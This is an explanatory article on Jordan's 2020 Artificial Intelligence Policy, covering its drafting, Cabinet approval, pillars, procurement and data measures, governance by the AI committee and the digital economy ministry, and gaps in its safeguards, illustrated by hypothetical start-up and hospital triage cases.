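# Jordan's Artificial Intelligence Policy of 2020

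## How the policy was drafted and approved

The Jordan Artificial Intelligence Policy 2020 makes Jordan's ministries and public agencies responsible for spreading artificial intelligence (AI) through the economy and the public sector, and for dealing with its risks. The Ministry of Digital Economy and Entrepreneurship wrote the policy, and the Council of Ministers, the Cabinet headed by the prime minister, approved it on 20 December 2020. It has 48 numbered paragraphs. The first 13 cover the introduction, scope and goals, and the other 35 are grouped under five "pillars": governance, the legislative and regulatory environment, digital infrastructure, the business and investment environment, and capacity building. On its AI web page, the ministry says the policy is meant to define the government's direction on AI in all vital economic sectors, prepare the legal and technical ground, and build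 Jordanian skills.

The ministry published the policy in Arabic, as *السياسة الأردنية للذكاء الاصطناعي* (2020), and in English, as *Jordan Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2020). The Arabic is the original, and the translation is loose in places. For example, the Arabic definition of AI covers systems that carry out tasks simulating human mental abilities, analyse their surroundings, learn from errors, and then predict, recommend, decide or act with some autonomy. The English definition mistakenly uses "stimulate" instead of "simulate" and adds a phrase about "traits associated with the human mind" that is not in the Arabic.

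### What a Cabinet policy can do

Jordan's AI policy needed only the Cabinet's approval, whereas a law would also have had to pass Parliament. *Cabinet passes draft investment law, access-to-information protocols* (2020), from the Jordanian news site Ammon News, reports that ministers passed the policy. At the same sitting, they ordered the only remaining step, which was to circulate it to government departments and agencies. They also endorsed a bill to amend the investment law, which still had to go to Parliament.

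Passing a law through Parliament can take a long time. In March 2021, the World Bank paper *Data Practices in MENA* (Barzelay, Khoury and colleagues) reported that Jordan's "long-awaited" personal data protection law was still under review before it could go to Parliament. Paragraph 28 of the AI policy makes any processing of personal data subject to that law "once enacted".

The policy contains no offences, fines or other penalties. In most of its paragraphs, the government "recognizes" or "is aware of" a need, and a named body must therefore address it. For instance, the Ministry of Education must plan changes to the school curriculum, and the Investment Commission must work out special terms for AI investors. Nearly all these bodies are public, and some, such as the council for vocational skills, already existed under their own laws.

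Paragraph 11 applies the policy to private companies, civil society organisations and individuals who develop or provide AI in Jordan, and to outside entities that work for the Kingdom's benefit. But the policy places few direct requirements on them. Under paragraph 47, "public and private sector stakeholders" are to retrain their workforces in AI, but there is no penalty for companies that don't. The nearest thing to a sanction is a planned grading of AI organisations, which would take into account compliance with a national ethics charter and determine which incentives each organisation could get. A company with a poor grade would lose a benefit but would not have broken a rule.

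In paragraph 8, the ministry lists the absence of legislation on AI, data sharing, privacy and algorithmic bias (systematic unfairness in a program's results) among the main challenges. Paragraph 19 orders a review of the law, but a Cabinet policy can't enact the missing legislation.

### From the 2018 General Policy to a first draft

The policy opens with two long quotations from the General Policy for the Information and Communication Technology and Postal Sectors 2018. In Article 8, the government set the goal of a digital economy that would raise the incomes of individual Jordanians by harnessing new technologies, and it named AI, blockchain (shared digital ledgers) and the Internet of Things (everyday objects connected to networks). In Article 61, on the information technology industry, the government observed that Jordan was already contributing to these three technologies. It renewed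 its support for the industry, aiming to make Jordan a regional hub for IT services and an exporter with its own intellectual property.

Neither article, as quoted, requires anyone to write an AI policy, but together they provided a mandate broad enough to support one. That mandate was economic. Both passages are about growth, income and exports, and neither mentions the risks of AI. The year in the General Policy's title is a little misleading, because the Cabinet approved the policy on 31 March 2019, by Decision 3921, according to the legal references in the ministry's later AI strategy, *الاستراتيجية الأردنية للذكاء الاصطناعي والخطة التنفيذية*.

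Jordan was working on its AI policy by early 2020. At the time, the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for patents and copyright, was collecting information from governments ahead of a meeting planned for that May. A patent examiner at Jordan's Ministry of Industry, Trade and Supply, in coordination with colleagues, filled in WIPO's questionnaire on AI policies, *استبيان بشأن سياسات الذكاء الاصطناعي*. The examiner reported that the government had formed a national AI committee to prepare a policy and that the digital economy ministry was working on the text, but did not list the committee's members.

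The reply sets out eight aims for the future policy:

- a suitable legal, regulatory and governance framework
- a national charter on AI ethics
- stronger skills, with updated curricula in higher and technical education
- support for scientific research
- public awareness of AI and its effects on society
- a better business environment, including a national classification of institutions working in AI and more investment
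- digital infrastructure
- better government services through the use of AI

Most of this survived into the approved policy, which also has eight goals, though not the same eight.

The examiner wrote in the WIPO reply that no draft was ready to publish, but that the ministry would put one on its website for public consultation. He added later in the form that the ministry would consult the industry and other interested parties once the text was in its final shape. It is uncertain whether it did, since no consultation notice or published comments are known for the 2020 policy. Their absence is a little surprising because the ministry held public consultations on other technology policies. The WIPO reply links to a notice extending the consultation on a cloud computing policy, and the ministry's *Public Consultations and Surveys* (2022) invited comments on the draft AI strategy for a month.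 The ministry may have consulted less visibly in 2020, for example through meetings, but if so, it is unknown what people told it and what it changed in response.

The ministry said it had outlined the AI policy in cooperation with Microsoft and with ESCWA, the United Nations' economic and social commission for Western Asia. It said this in a statement about a later agreement with Japan's development agency, which Ammon News carried in *Ministry of Digital Economy, JICA sign agreement*. The article gives no detail of what Microsoft or ESCWA contributed, and the policy mentions neither. The policy encourages the use of cloud platforms, which Microsoft sells (paragraph 31), but it also calls for government buyers to give priority to open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse (paragraph 20). These provisions are not enough evidence to judge Microsoft's influence on the policy.

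### The earlier draft and what changed

The ministry's website also holds a second Arabic text with almost the same title, *السياسة الأردنية للذكاء الاصطناعي لسنة 2020* (2020). It has four pillars and 44 paragraphs. It isn't labelled a draft and doesn't invite comments, and the cover gives only the ministry, its Policies and Strategies Directorate and the year, so the text's place in the sequence has to be inferred from its wording.

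Judging by the wording, the four-pillar text is very probably the earlier draft, written close to the time of the WIPO reply, and the five-pillar text is what the Cabinet passed. The WIPO reply has a long clause about the opportunities AI offers for reaching the UN's Sustainable Development Goals and for the "fourth industrial revolution", a common label for the spread of digital technology through industry. The same clause appears word for word in paragraph 5 of the four-pillar text but not in paragraph 5 of the five-pillar text. On the day the policy was approved, Ammon News described it as creating an enabling environment in its "legislative, regulatory and technological aspects". That matches the second goal of the five-pillar text, whereas the four-pillar text has a goal on legislative and regulatory frameworks but doesn't list all three aspects together.

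Much of the difference from the draft is rearrangement. The ministry split up the draft's one very large pillar, which covered managing the environment around AI.

| Subject | Pillar in the earlier draft | Pillar in the approved policy |
|---|---|---|
| Legislation and the ethics charter | Managing the environment around AI | Legislative and regulatory environment |
| Regulatory sandbox | Digital infrastructure | Legislative and regulatory environment |
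| Research and development | Managing the environment around AI | Business and investment environment |
| Public-private partnership | Managing the environment around AI | Business and investment environment |
| Awareness, education and skills | Managing the environment around AI | Capacity building |

Moving the regulatory sandbox makes sense because it has more to do with regulation than with cables and data centres. A sandbox is a supervised setting in which developers try out a new system before regulators apply or change the ordinary rules.

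Other changes affected the substance. In paragraph 2 of the draft, the ministry cited unnamed global studies forecasting that AI's contribution to the economy would reach between 5% and 25% of GDP, depending on how technologically advanced a country was. It also gave percentages for the expected growth in graduates and in the share of technical universities. The approved text keeps all three predictions but removes the numbers. (In another translation error, the English version refers to the number of technical universities instead of their share.) The ministry can't have rejected the GDP forecast entirely, since the same range appears in the introduction to the strategy two years later. No explanation for the removal is on record, but the range may have seemed too wide and too poorly sourced to open a Cabinet paper.

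The place of the national ethics charter, which became the ethics code of 2022, also changed between versions. The WIPO reply listed it as a separate aim. The draft policy combined it with the legal framework in the seventh goal, and paragraph 20 instructed the committee in charge of the policy to prepare the charter. The approved policy keeps only this instruction, as paragraph 21. The change probably didn't make the charter less important, because the committee still had to prepare it. The ministry also added civil society organisations to the bodies that were to help write the charter, told the drafters to draw on international practice, and dropped a phrase about revising the charter as needed.

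The draft went further on schools than the approved policy. Paragraph 28 of the draft proposed AI as a separate subject in schools and universities, along with tools that would let pupils train machine-learning systems to recognise text, numbers, images or sounds. Paragraph 42 of the approved policy drops the separate subject. Instead, the Ministry of Education is to revise existing subjects to include more of the mathematics and algorithms that AI uses, and more programming in computing classes. This is easier to carry out because it needs no new slot in the timetable, but it is harder to check afterwards whether it was done. In a smaller change, the approved policy drops the draft's plan for simple publications, such as cartoon stories, to explain AI to children, and includes cartoon story writing as a teaching method.

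The draft already called for a study of procurement rules that would favour Jordanian entrepreneurs and companies, and the approved text adds the priority for open-source programs and open standards. Paragraph 22, which has no equivalent in the draft, requires government entities to assess the risks of AI systems to privacy, data security and jobs, and the risk of racial discrimination, and to report them to the ministry. The English translation is weaker than the Arabic original on both procurement and risk. It says officials "must aim to" review procurement requirements and assess risks, whereas the Arabic requires them to do both.

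The ministry also made smaller additions. It assigned the telecommunications regulator to plan higher standards for AI-related imports and exports, added a paragraph supporting open interfaces through which outside programs can reach government data, and warned that AI businesses can easily leave a country with difficult taxes or procedures. The clauses on governance also changed.

### The date of approval

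The policy was almost certainly approved on Sunday 20 December 2020, although later documents confuse the date. Ammon News reported the approval that evening, after a session under Prime Minister Bisher Khasawneh. A year later, the ministry also gave the month as December 2020, in a statement that Ammon News carried in *Ministry to draft national charter for ethics of artificial intelligence technology* (2021).

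The decision's number, 659, comes from the AI strategy, whose Arabic and English versions both date the decision to 20 December 2022. The day and month are right, but the year must be a misprint for 2020, which the translator presumably copied. A ministry brochure dates the policy to December 2020 and the strategy to October 2022, so a decision made in December 2022 would have come after the strategy that cites it as a legal basis.

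The decision numbers support the same conclusion. The strategy also cites Cabinet Decision 5602, of 30 January 2022, when Khasawneh, who took office in October 2020, was still prime minister. If the numbering restarts with each government, which would explain how Decision 3921 could date from as early as March 2019, then Decision 659 dates from the first months of his term.

Digital Watch, an online observatory of digital policy, gives another date, listing *Jordan Artificial Intelligence policy* (2021) under April 2021, four months after the Cabinet passed the policy. Its summary includes the same five pillars as the approved text, so this is the same document, not a later revision. The English version may have gone online in April 2021, but the entry gives no reason for the date.

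## What the policy set out to do in government and the economy

### Definition, scope and vision

Under the policy's Arabic definition, a program counts as AI only if it simulates human mental abilities, learns from errors and acts with some autonomy, so automating a task is not enough. The slip "stimulate" does not recur in the ministry's *Jordan Digital Transformation Strategy* (2020), which uses "mimic", or on its AI web page, which uses "simulate".

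The policy's definition of AI includes learning from errors, which the ministry's earlier draft didn't mention. Taken literally, this excludes software that only follows rules written by hand, such as a program that approves a benefit claim when the applicant meets five fixed conditions. Officials probably didn't mean to be so strict, but it could matter to a company hoping for an AI tax break, because the policy has no other test of what AI is.

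Paragraph 11 applies broadly, with no exemptions by size or sector. It would cover a bank that uses a learning system to score loan applications, or a foreign company that runs such a system for a Jordanian ministry. Someone who only uses a chatbot would not be covered.

The government's vision, set out in paragraph 10, is to make AI an essential part of how public and private institutions improve their work. In the Arabic text, the government aims to put Jordan at the forefront of the countries in the region that benefit from AI, and to protect society from any harm. This ambition concerns the use of AI, so a small country could achieve it largely with systems developed elsewhere. Two years later, in *Jordan's Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Plan 2023-2027*, the ministry raised the ambition to making Jordan "a regional leader in artificial intelligence".

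### The eight goals

Paragraph 12 contains the policy's eight goals. In plain words, the government wanted to:

1. get all the vital sectors of the economy using AI
2. put in place the laws, rules and technology that AI needs
3. build digital infrastructure that keeps up with AI
4. train Jordanian specialists and use their knowledge in every sector
5. have public bodies use more AI and form partnerships with private companies
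6. make Jordan a better place to run an AI business, with more investment and support for start-ups
7. build a lasting system for AI research, development and testing
8. raise awareness of AI, and confidence in it, in government and among the public

The earlier draft listed research first and the use of AI across the economy second. The new order suits the policy, which is mostly about getting AI into use. In the goal on business, the ministry promised "material" support for AI initiatives in the draft but only "support" in the approved text, which leaves the kind of support open.

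### Why government came first

According to paragraph 6, the ministry made AI in the public sector a priority to make government services more efficient, increase people's trust in them, make Jordanians more open to AI, attract investment and support the local industry. Paragraph 20 helps explain the last aim, since it describes government as the largest driver and consumer of technology. A ministry that buys from a young Jordanian company gives it income and a customer it can name to other buyers.

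The plan depends on public bodies being good customers, but the ministry's digital transformation strategy listed a lack of competent staff, bureaucratic procedures and limited budgets among the obstacles to digital projects.

The policy makes it hard to tell which sectors mattered most. In paragraph 5, the government hopes to improve its own performance in education, health, agriculture, industry and the environment. In paragraph 6, it plans to work with private companies in all sectors, but especially health, education, energy and clean technology, financial services, transport, telecommunications and cybersecurity. Only health and education are on both lists. Water is on neither, though it comes up later as a subject for research centres. The policy leaves the AI committee to settle the priorities.

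The ministry cites unnamed international studies on jobs. It accepts that some traditional jobs are likely to disappear, and expects new ones in data analysis and in maintaining, running and developing AI systems. It also predicts more demand for mathematics, statistics, software and medical skills. It doesn't estimate how many jobs Jordan might lose or gain, or name the occupations most at risk. The draft mentioned a possible effect on unemployment rates, but the approved text refers only to labour. In response, the policy aims to keep and develop skilled Jordanians in the face of regional and global competition. That helps people who already have the right skills or can learn them, but the policy offers no income support for a clerk who loses a job and can't retrain.

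### Procurement

Paragraph 20 requires the ministry to review government purchasing rules with the Procurement Department and the AI committee, so that public bodies can buy AI more easily. The review is to favour open-source programs and solutions based on open standards, which make it easier for public bodies to change supplier. It is also to give "the highest priority" to Jordanian entrepreneurs and start-ups.

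These preferences can conflict. A foreign supplier might offer an open-source system while a start-up in Amman offers a closed one, and the policy doesn't specify which should win. It also doesn't specify how large an advantage to give, so officials could award a local bid a few extra points or exclude all others. The digital transformation strategy is more precise on open source and directs public bodies to include it in at least 50% of relevant tenders "where possible". Public bodies could use that qualifier to excuse missing the target, but an auditor could still count the tenders that include open source.

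Paragraph 39 calls for the council in charge of public-private partnerships to give priority to projects that use AI, including joint research, and to entrepreneurial AI companies in government tenders. Paragraph 40 adds pilot projects as a way for the state to help the local industry. Because these projects involve public services, the ministry must write rules for monitoring them, holding people accountable and limiting damage.

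### Data, cloud services and networks

AI systems learn from data, which was often hard to get from the Jordanian state in 2020. That year, the UN ranked Jordan 104th out of 193 countries for open government data. The ministry cited the ranking in its digital transformation strategy and admitted that the number of published data sets was "modest". Barzelay and colleagues found that public bodies shared data inconsistently, that universities and civil society had limited access to it, and that few people used the data sets already on the government's portal.

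Paragraphs 26 to 30 set out what public bodies and the ministry must do about this:

- **Classification:** Public bodies must apply the government's 2020 policy on classifying and managing data, which includes controls on how they protect it.
- **Open data:** They must also carry out the existing open data policy, so that the public gets more government data of better quality. The ministry is to consider whether standard formats are needed.
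- **Shared data stores:** The ministry must set up and run stores of data that participants share voluntarily. It must write rules on their rights and responsibilities, and the data must meet requirements on privacy and anonymity.
- **Open APIs:** The ministry must prepare the technical and organisational requirements for open application programming interfaces (APIs), through which one program can request data from another. With one of these, a start-up that plans bus routes could draw on government traffic data directly instead of asking an official for a spreadsheet.

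Only the shared data stores look new, since the government already had policies on classification and open data, and the ministry had written one on open APIs in 2020. Repeating existing policies can still be useful when officials have been slow to follow them, and Barzelay and colleagues thought Jordan was better at adopting data policies than at carrying them out. But in the digital transformation strategy, the ministry blamed this on bureaucracy, disputes over who owned data, and the reluctance of some bodies to take responsibility for it. The rules for the shared stores might resolve some of these problems, though only for data that its owners choose to share.

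Paragraph 31 only encourages cloud services, which let customers rent storage and computing power over the internet. The details are in *The Jordan Cloud Platforms and Services Policy (2020)*, which lets public bodies combine a government-run cloud with services from qualified local providers. The telecommunications regulator oversees the providers. The cloud policy is also meant to help small companies, which could use such services instead of buying their own servers.

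Paragraph 24 calls for more investment in networks, including 5G and the Internet of Things. The Arabic text also calls for local internet exchange points, where networks pass traffic directly to one another, but the English version has the vaguer "network access points". No particular body is responsible for finding the investment. Barzelay and colleagues reported that Jordan planned to introduce 5G by 2023 and was still extending its 3G and 4G coverage.

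### Research and investment

The policy makes the National Center for Innovation, which the government set up under a 2018 regulation, the main coordinator of academic work on AI. The ministry wants the center to build a network of researchers, gather their work in one place and support public and private research institutions. The center is also meant to hold an annual meeting in Jordan for local, regional and international researchers. It can work with the Scientific Research Support Fund, part of the higher education ministry, to bring universities, government and companies together.

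The policy requires the digital economy ministry to start regular AI research programmes in existing centres and to set up new centres or laboratories around the country, according to each region's needs and strengths. Its examples are agriculture and education in the north; health, education and transport in the centre; and energy and water in the south. It does not specify how many centres to set up, who will host them or when they will open.

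The policy relies heavily on tax exemptions to attract private money, and it assigns them to three groups of officials. Under paragraph 34, the ministry and the AI committee must develop exemptions or cheap finance for companies that do AI research. Under paragraph 37, the ministries for the digital economy, planning and finance must work out exemptions and other incentives for AI investment, and the finance ministry must study whether they make economic sense. Under paragraph 38, the Investment Commission must prepare special terms for AI investors, which can include exemptions, research grants and simpler bidding for contracts. Nobody is assigned to combine the three schemes, so a company that did research and also wanted to expand might have to deal with all of them.

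### Schools, universities and skills

The Ministry of Education must change the school mathematics and computing curricula, train teachers to teach AI, and recruit people with the necessary skills where needed. The Ministry of Higher Education and Scientific Research must consult universities and others on a plan to adapt degree courses to the labour market. The government also wants specialised AI degrees at more than one university (paragraph 9).

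The forecast in paragraph 2, that Jordan would have more graduates in AI-related subjects within five years, was at least right about the direction of change. In the AI strategy, the ministry counted 20 universities offering AI degrees and about 3,000 students. In its slides from December 2025, it counted 27 universities and 11,700 students. The second count explicitly includes data science, so a broader definition may explain some of the increase. Both counts also cover students who have not yet graduated. Demand for these degrees might have grown without the policy.

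For training outside universities, the policy relies on the Technical and Vocational Skills Development Council, which must study which AI skills Jordan and the wider world need, and consult the public. Every year, the council must report to the commission for vocational skills on the skills likely to be in demand and recommend what to do. The ministry must then follow up the recommendations with the commission. This is one of the better-designed measures in the policy because it specifies who writes the report, who receives it and how often it is due.

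The policy plans awareness programmes and courses for civil servants. Under paragraph 48, agreements between public and private institutions could include fellowships, in which civil servants would work for a private company for a limited period. The English version also seems to encourage civil servants to start their own companies, but the Arabic more naturally means that the awareness events should help members of the public do so.

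### How the classification of AI entities would work

The policy connects several of these measures through its planned grading of AI organisations, which it calls the classification of AI entities. The process in paragraphs 35 to 37 would go roughly like this:

1. The ministry writes the criteria together with the Companies Control Department and the trade ministry, among others. An organisation is to be judged on whether it complies with the national ethics charter, works with research institutions and offers products that serve national priorities.
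2. Each organisation receives a grade. The policy doesn't specify how many grades there are, who awards them or how an organisation can appeal.
3. The ministry explains the system to organisations and tells them how to move up.
4. The grade determines which incentives the organisation can get, such as tax exemptions.

The ministry's project cards for its later strategy, *الخطة التنفيذية للاستراتيجية الأردنية للذكاء الاصطناعي 2023-2027*, also offer priority in government tenders for a good grade. They schedule the criteria for 2024-2025 and the incentives for 2026-2027.

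Suppose a start-up in Irbid, in the north, has an app that diagnoses crop diseases from farmers' photographs. The app learns from its errors, so it meets the definition of AI, and the company comes under paragraph 11 as a developer. Suppose also that the ministry has created three grades, from C up to A, and the company applies for one. It does well on research because it works with a local university. Its case on national priorities is less certain because agriculture is in paragraph 5 but not paragraph 6, though the official accepts it. On ethics, the company can show that it protects farmers' data, but it has no procedure for a farmer who loses a crop after a wrong diagnosis.

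The ministry gives the company a B and explains what is missing. The company sets up a complaints procedure, moves up to an A, and qualifies for a larger tax exemption and priority in tenders. If it isn't making a profit yet, an income tax exemption is worth little, so priority in tenders matters more.

In this example, a voluntary ethics code has changed how a company behaves, because ignoring the code would have cost it money. Linking incentives to the code is probably the cleverest idea in the policy, but it has limits. Compliance is only one criterion and has no stated weight, so a company with strong research links might get a good grade despite poor ethics. Someone also has to check companies' claims, and the ministry scheduled a system for tracking compliance for 2025-2026, a year later than the criteria. A large foreign supplier that doesn't need Jordanian incentives could ignore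 the grading.

### No budget, few deadlines and a conflict over competition

The policy has no budget and no numerical targets. It sets a few recurring dates, such as for the skills council's annual report, but most tasks, including studying incentives, have no deadline.

The ministry was more specific in its digital transformation strategy than in the AI policy. The strategy told public bodies to finish classifying their data before mid-2021, called for a platform for government APIs before the end of 2020, and made the Cabinet responsible for providing funds. It also promised to bring the personal data protection law into force by the beginning of 2021, but the bill had not even reached Parliament when the World Bank paper came out in March 2021.

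Helping local companies also conflicts with keeping the market competitive. In paragraph 35, the government insists on maintaining competition between AI companies, yet it wants Jordanian start-ups to have the highest priority in public purchasing. If officials take that literally, they may pay more for worse systems, and companies that can rely on government contracts have less reason to become good enough to export. The argument for the preference is that a start-up without a record can't win its first contract, however good its product is, and a government pilot gives it that record. The policy doesn't limit the preference to pilots and small contracts or end it after a few years, though either would make the two aims easier to reconcile.

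The policy arguably had good reason to leave figures and dates to a later document. It gives the AI committee the job of developing a strategic framework and plans for each sector, so setting targets before the committee had started work would have been odd. Officials also needed to know where Jordan stood. For the later AI strategy, the ministry held meetings and workshops with institutions and counted 584 AI researchers and more than 75 AI companies. It then set six targets, including 50 new start-ups, 15,000 trainees and 25 government projects that use AI. Similar targets in 2020 might have been little better than guesses.

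As a result, for about two years nobody could say whether the policy was on course. Complaints about the gap between plans and action have also outlasted the policy. Jordan News' *Experts Urge Jordan to Update National AI Strategy After Strong Showing* reports that experts welcomed Jordan's above-average regional score in a 2026 index of responsible AI, but warned that the country had to move from designing policy to implementing it.

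Funding was also still unresolved in the later strategy. The ministry planned to approach donors and rated a lack of financial resources as a high risk. The strategy's project cards give dates and responsible bodies, but no costs.

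## Who was to carry it out, and the safeguards it required

The policy gives tasks to more than a dozen public bodies. The two most important are a new committee, which was to do the planning, and the digital economy ministry, which was to do much of the work and check the results.

### The AI committee and the ministry

Paragraph 14 provides for a National Ministerial Committee for Artificial Intelligence, which the Cabinet forms and the digital economy minister chairs. Its members come from public bodies in data-rich sectors, which the Ministry of Digital Economy and Entrepreneurship listed as health, education, finance, energy, clean technology, cyberspace, transport, justice and community protection. Companies, civil society organisations, universities and research bodies also have representatives. The policy doesn't set the number of members, the share from outside government, who chooses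 those outside members, or how often the committee meets.

The committee must draw up a strategic framework for adopting AI in all the priority sectors. It also writes plans for individual sectors, including market analysis and procedures, and can set up smaller committees to carry out those plans. It sends its recommendations to the Cabinet. The policy gives it no power over other ministries, so a plan for hospitals would presumably need the health minister's agreement or a Cabinet decision.

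Nearly all of this work is about growth. Under paragraphs 15 to 17, the committee is to speed up the adoption of AI, offer incentives, make as much data available as possible and remove obstacles to the field. Harm comes up only in the next part of the policy, where the committee is also told to prepare an ethics charter and discuss risks with the ministry, so the same people promote AI and decide how much weight to give its risks.

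Under paragraph 18, the ministry monitors the policy's progress and reports to the committee every year, using "smart self-assessment tools" that the policy doesn't describe. It must also review and update the policy together with the relevant authorities. The policy limits the "review period" to four years. This probably refers to the time between reviews rather than the length of a single review, in which case the first review was due by the end of 2024.

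### What changed from the earlier draft

The governance clauses are among the parts of the policy that changed most.

| | Earlier draft | Approved policy |
|---|---|---|
| Chair of the AI committee | No rule | The digital economy minister |
| Main role of the committee | Central coordinator of AI, with a general regulatory framework | Planning and support for rapid adoption |
| Gaps in the law | The committee proposes legislation | The ministry studies existing legislation |
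| Staff | A dedicated AI unit in the ministry | No rule |
| Progress reports | Every six months | Every year |
| Review of the policy | No deadline | At least every four years |
| Risk assessment by public bodies | No rule | Compulsory in the Arabic text |

The biggest loss from the ministry's earlier draft was probably the unit that would have followed up the policy, written the half-yearly reports, prepared the criteria for grading AI organisations and managed public awareness work. Its head would have had to explain late reports. The approved policy leaves this work to the ministry as a whole, where it competes with the ministry's other duties. No reason for the cut is on record. Cost may explain it, or officials may have thought that a Cabinet policy shouldn't fix a ministry's internal structure. The need remained, and the ministry's slides from December 2025 name the head of a directorate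 for AI and advanced technologies.

The draft also gave the committee a stronger legal role. The committee was to set a general regulatory framework "without specifying particular technologies", check that existing laws suited AI, and propose new ones. Such a framework might oblige public bodies to give reasons for automated decisions, whatever type of program produced them. That rule would also have covered the chatbots that became popular from late 2022, which a rule about one technique of 2020 might have missed. The approved text still lets the committee recommend a law to the Cabinet, but no longer makes it responsible for finding gaps in the law.

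The approved version is clearer than the draft about who does what. Paragraph 19 assigns the ministry a study of the legislation, which the draft had called for without saying who would do it. Naming a chair also helps, because someone has to call the first meeting. The four-year limit is useful too, since AI changes quickly and officials can easily forget an old policy. Overall, though, the changes shifted work to the ministry and halved the number of times it had to account for that work.

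### The safeguards

The ministry had already named missing legislation as one of the main challenges, so most of the safeguards were steps the government could take without Parliament.

**The ethics charter.** Paragraph 21 lists weak accountability, unclear decisions, injustice and biased data analysis as concerns that may slow the adoption of AI. In response, the committee must prepare a national charter of principles and guidelines on accountability, transparency, impartiality and privacy. Impartiality and accountability need more work than the policy suggests. In the ministry's Arabic text, impartiality means that a system shouldn't concentrate on one category of data and ignore others. A recruitment program trained only on men's applications would fail that test, but a program trained on complete data can still be unfair if the past decisions in the data were unfair. The policy also attaches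 accountability to AI systems instead of to people. A program can't apologise or pay compensation, so the charter's drafters had to decide who would be responsible for doing so.

The paragraph sets no deadline and doesn't make the charter binding. In practice, the ministry took over the drafting. It formed and headed the drafting committee after workshops with AI experts, lawyers and rights advocates, according to Jordan News' *Ministry to draft national charter on artificial intelligence ethics*.

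**Risk assessment.** The most direct safeguard is in paragraph 22, which requires public bodies to assess and report the risks to privacy, data security and jobs, and the risk of racial discrimination. The ministry studies their reports and discusses them with the committee so that the government can limit the risks. The Arabic text also requires each body to work out how it would prepare for and reduce the risks, a step missing from the English text.

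The duty doesn't extend to private companies, even though the policy as a whole applies to them. The paragraph also doesn't specify whether a public body must finish its assessment before it starts using a system. The list of risks surprisingly omits the chance that a system gets the answer wrong, and it also leaves out discrimination by sex, age or disability.

In paragraph 23, the ministry accepts that existing rules may hinder the use of AI in the public sector, because the data and the resulting decisions are sensitive. It must therefore set up a regulatory sandbox to evaluate the output of experimental AI systems. Testing a system before relying on it protects the public, but the sandbox's stated purpose is to help government bodies overcome obstacles, some of which may exist for good reason. The policy doesn't specify who can enter the sandbox, how long a trial lasts, how a system can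 fail one, or which rules the ministry may relax. Since a Cabinet policy can't override a law, the ministry could presumably relax only rules that the government itself has the power to change.

Paragraph 40 requires the ministry to write controls on the adoption of AI by public bodies, but only when they adopt it through partnerships with companies. The draft included the same duty in its section on partnerships, but worded it to cover AI adoption in general. The narrower wording leaves out systems that public bodies build themselves, which can do just as much damage.

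**Personal data.** The approved text added a rule on following the personal data protection law "once enacted". Apart from the requirements for the shared data stores, the policy has no interim rule for personal data. In the AI strategy of 2022, the Ministry of Digital Economy and Entrepreneurship still described the law as taking effect later. The Cabinet approved a draft regulation on a data protection unit only in September 2025, according to the ministry's news page.

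### An invented example: ranking patients in a hospital

In a hypothetical case, a public hospital in Zarqa has a crowded emergency department, and a company in Amman offers it a program that ranks waiting patients by urgency, using their age, symptoms, pulse and blood pressure. The program was trained on the hospital's old records, and nurses can change the order it suggests.

The hospital starts with the risk assessment. It considers privacy and data breaches, because the company would handle medical records. It also checks whether the program ranks any ethnic group lower than it should, and whether management plans to cut nursing jobs. These are the only risks listed in paragraph 22. The list omits the worst danger, that the program sends someone with a heart attack to the back of the queue. A careful hospital would include this anyway, and could cite the paragraph's opening words about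 the harm that automated decisions may cause, but a hospital could leave it out and still cover every listed risk. To follow the Arabic text, the hospital also plans how to limit the risks: a nurse will check the ranking every 15 minutes, and staff will go back to their old method if the program fails.

Next, the hospital sends its findings to the digital economy ministry, which discusses them with the AI committee. The policy sets no deadline for a reply and doesn't require the hospital to wait for one. It also doesn't specify whether the hospital needs approval or who may refuse it. The health ministry could probably stop the project through its ordinary authority over public hospitals. If the digital economy ministry objected and the health ministry didn't, the two ministers might have to take the dispute to the Cabinet.

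Suppose the ministry is interested and puts the program in the sandbox. For three months, the program ranks patients in the background while nurses still decide the real order. The nurses judge 200 patients to be in immediate danger. The program puts 188 of them at the top and 12 further down, and 9 of those 12 are over 75. A trial should discover problems like this, and no patient has come to harm. But someone now has to decide whether 188 out of 200 is good enough, and whether the company must fix the problem with older patients first. The policy sets no pass mark, and it doesn't require a doctor to take part in the decision or the hospital to tell patients about the trial.

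Because a private company supplies the program, the controls in paragraph 40 should apply if the hospital adopts it through a partnership. If the ministry hasn't written those controls yet, the hospital can rely only on its contract. The paragraph wouldn't apply if the hospital's own programmers had built the same tool.

A year later, the program is in daily use. A woman with appendicitis waits five hours because it ranked her low and a busy nurse accepted the ranking. She wants to know why, and to complain. The policy gives her no right to learn that a program was involved, to get an explanation or to have a person review the decision. She can still complain to the hospital or go to court, but she may not know enough to make her case. The ethics charter could direct the hospital to be transparent, but paragraph 21 doesn't create anywhere for her to complain.

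Gaps like these have outlasted the policy. In Jordan News' *Experts Urge Jordan to Update National AI Strategy*, the telecommunications expert Wasfi Al-Safadi called for clear rights and effective ways to seek redress. He noted that Jordan's binding AI framework of 2025 applies only to banks, so it does not cover the hospital.

### A ministry that reports to its own minister

The main weakness of the arrangement is that the ministry assesses its own work and reports to a committee chaired by its own minister. The ministry also promotes AI, runs the sandbox, receives the risk reports and reviews the policy. The officials who write the annual report therefore work for the same minister as those who would be responsible if the sandbox were badly run.

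Other committee members could object, and a finance ministry official or a law professor might well ask why a task was late, but the policy doesn't guarantee them a vote. It also doesn't require anyone to publish the report or send it to Parliament, and it gives no role to Jordan's Audit Bureau, which reports to Parliament. A journalist could request a report under the access to information law, but would first need to know the report existed.

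There is still a good case for a single lead ministry. Jordan has a small administration, and the digital economy ministry had already complained of a shortage of competent staff for digital projects. A separate AI regulator in 2020 would have competed for the same few specialists and had few AI systems to regulate. A hospital with a question would have had two offices to call instead of one. A minister can also raise a problem directly in Cabinet, which the head of a new agency usually can't.

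Some later evidence supports this view. Jordan News' *Jordan Ranks Second Regionally and 49th Globally in the Responsible AI Index* reports that in 2026 Jordan came 34th of 135 countries and territories for its use of AI in public services. It did especially well on procurement and staff training but scored zero on public disclosure of the algorithms that government uses. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People* found that only 18% of countries require such disclosure. The index mostly reflects work done after 2022, so it can't show what the 2020 policy caused. Still, the scores fit the policy, which gives detailed instructions on procurement and training but none on disclosure.

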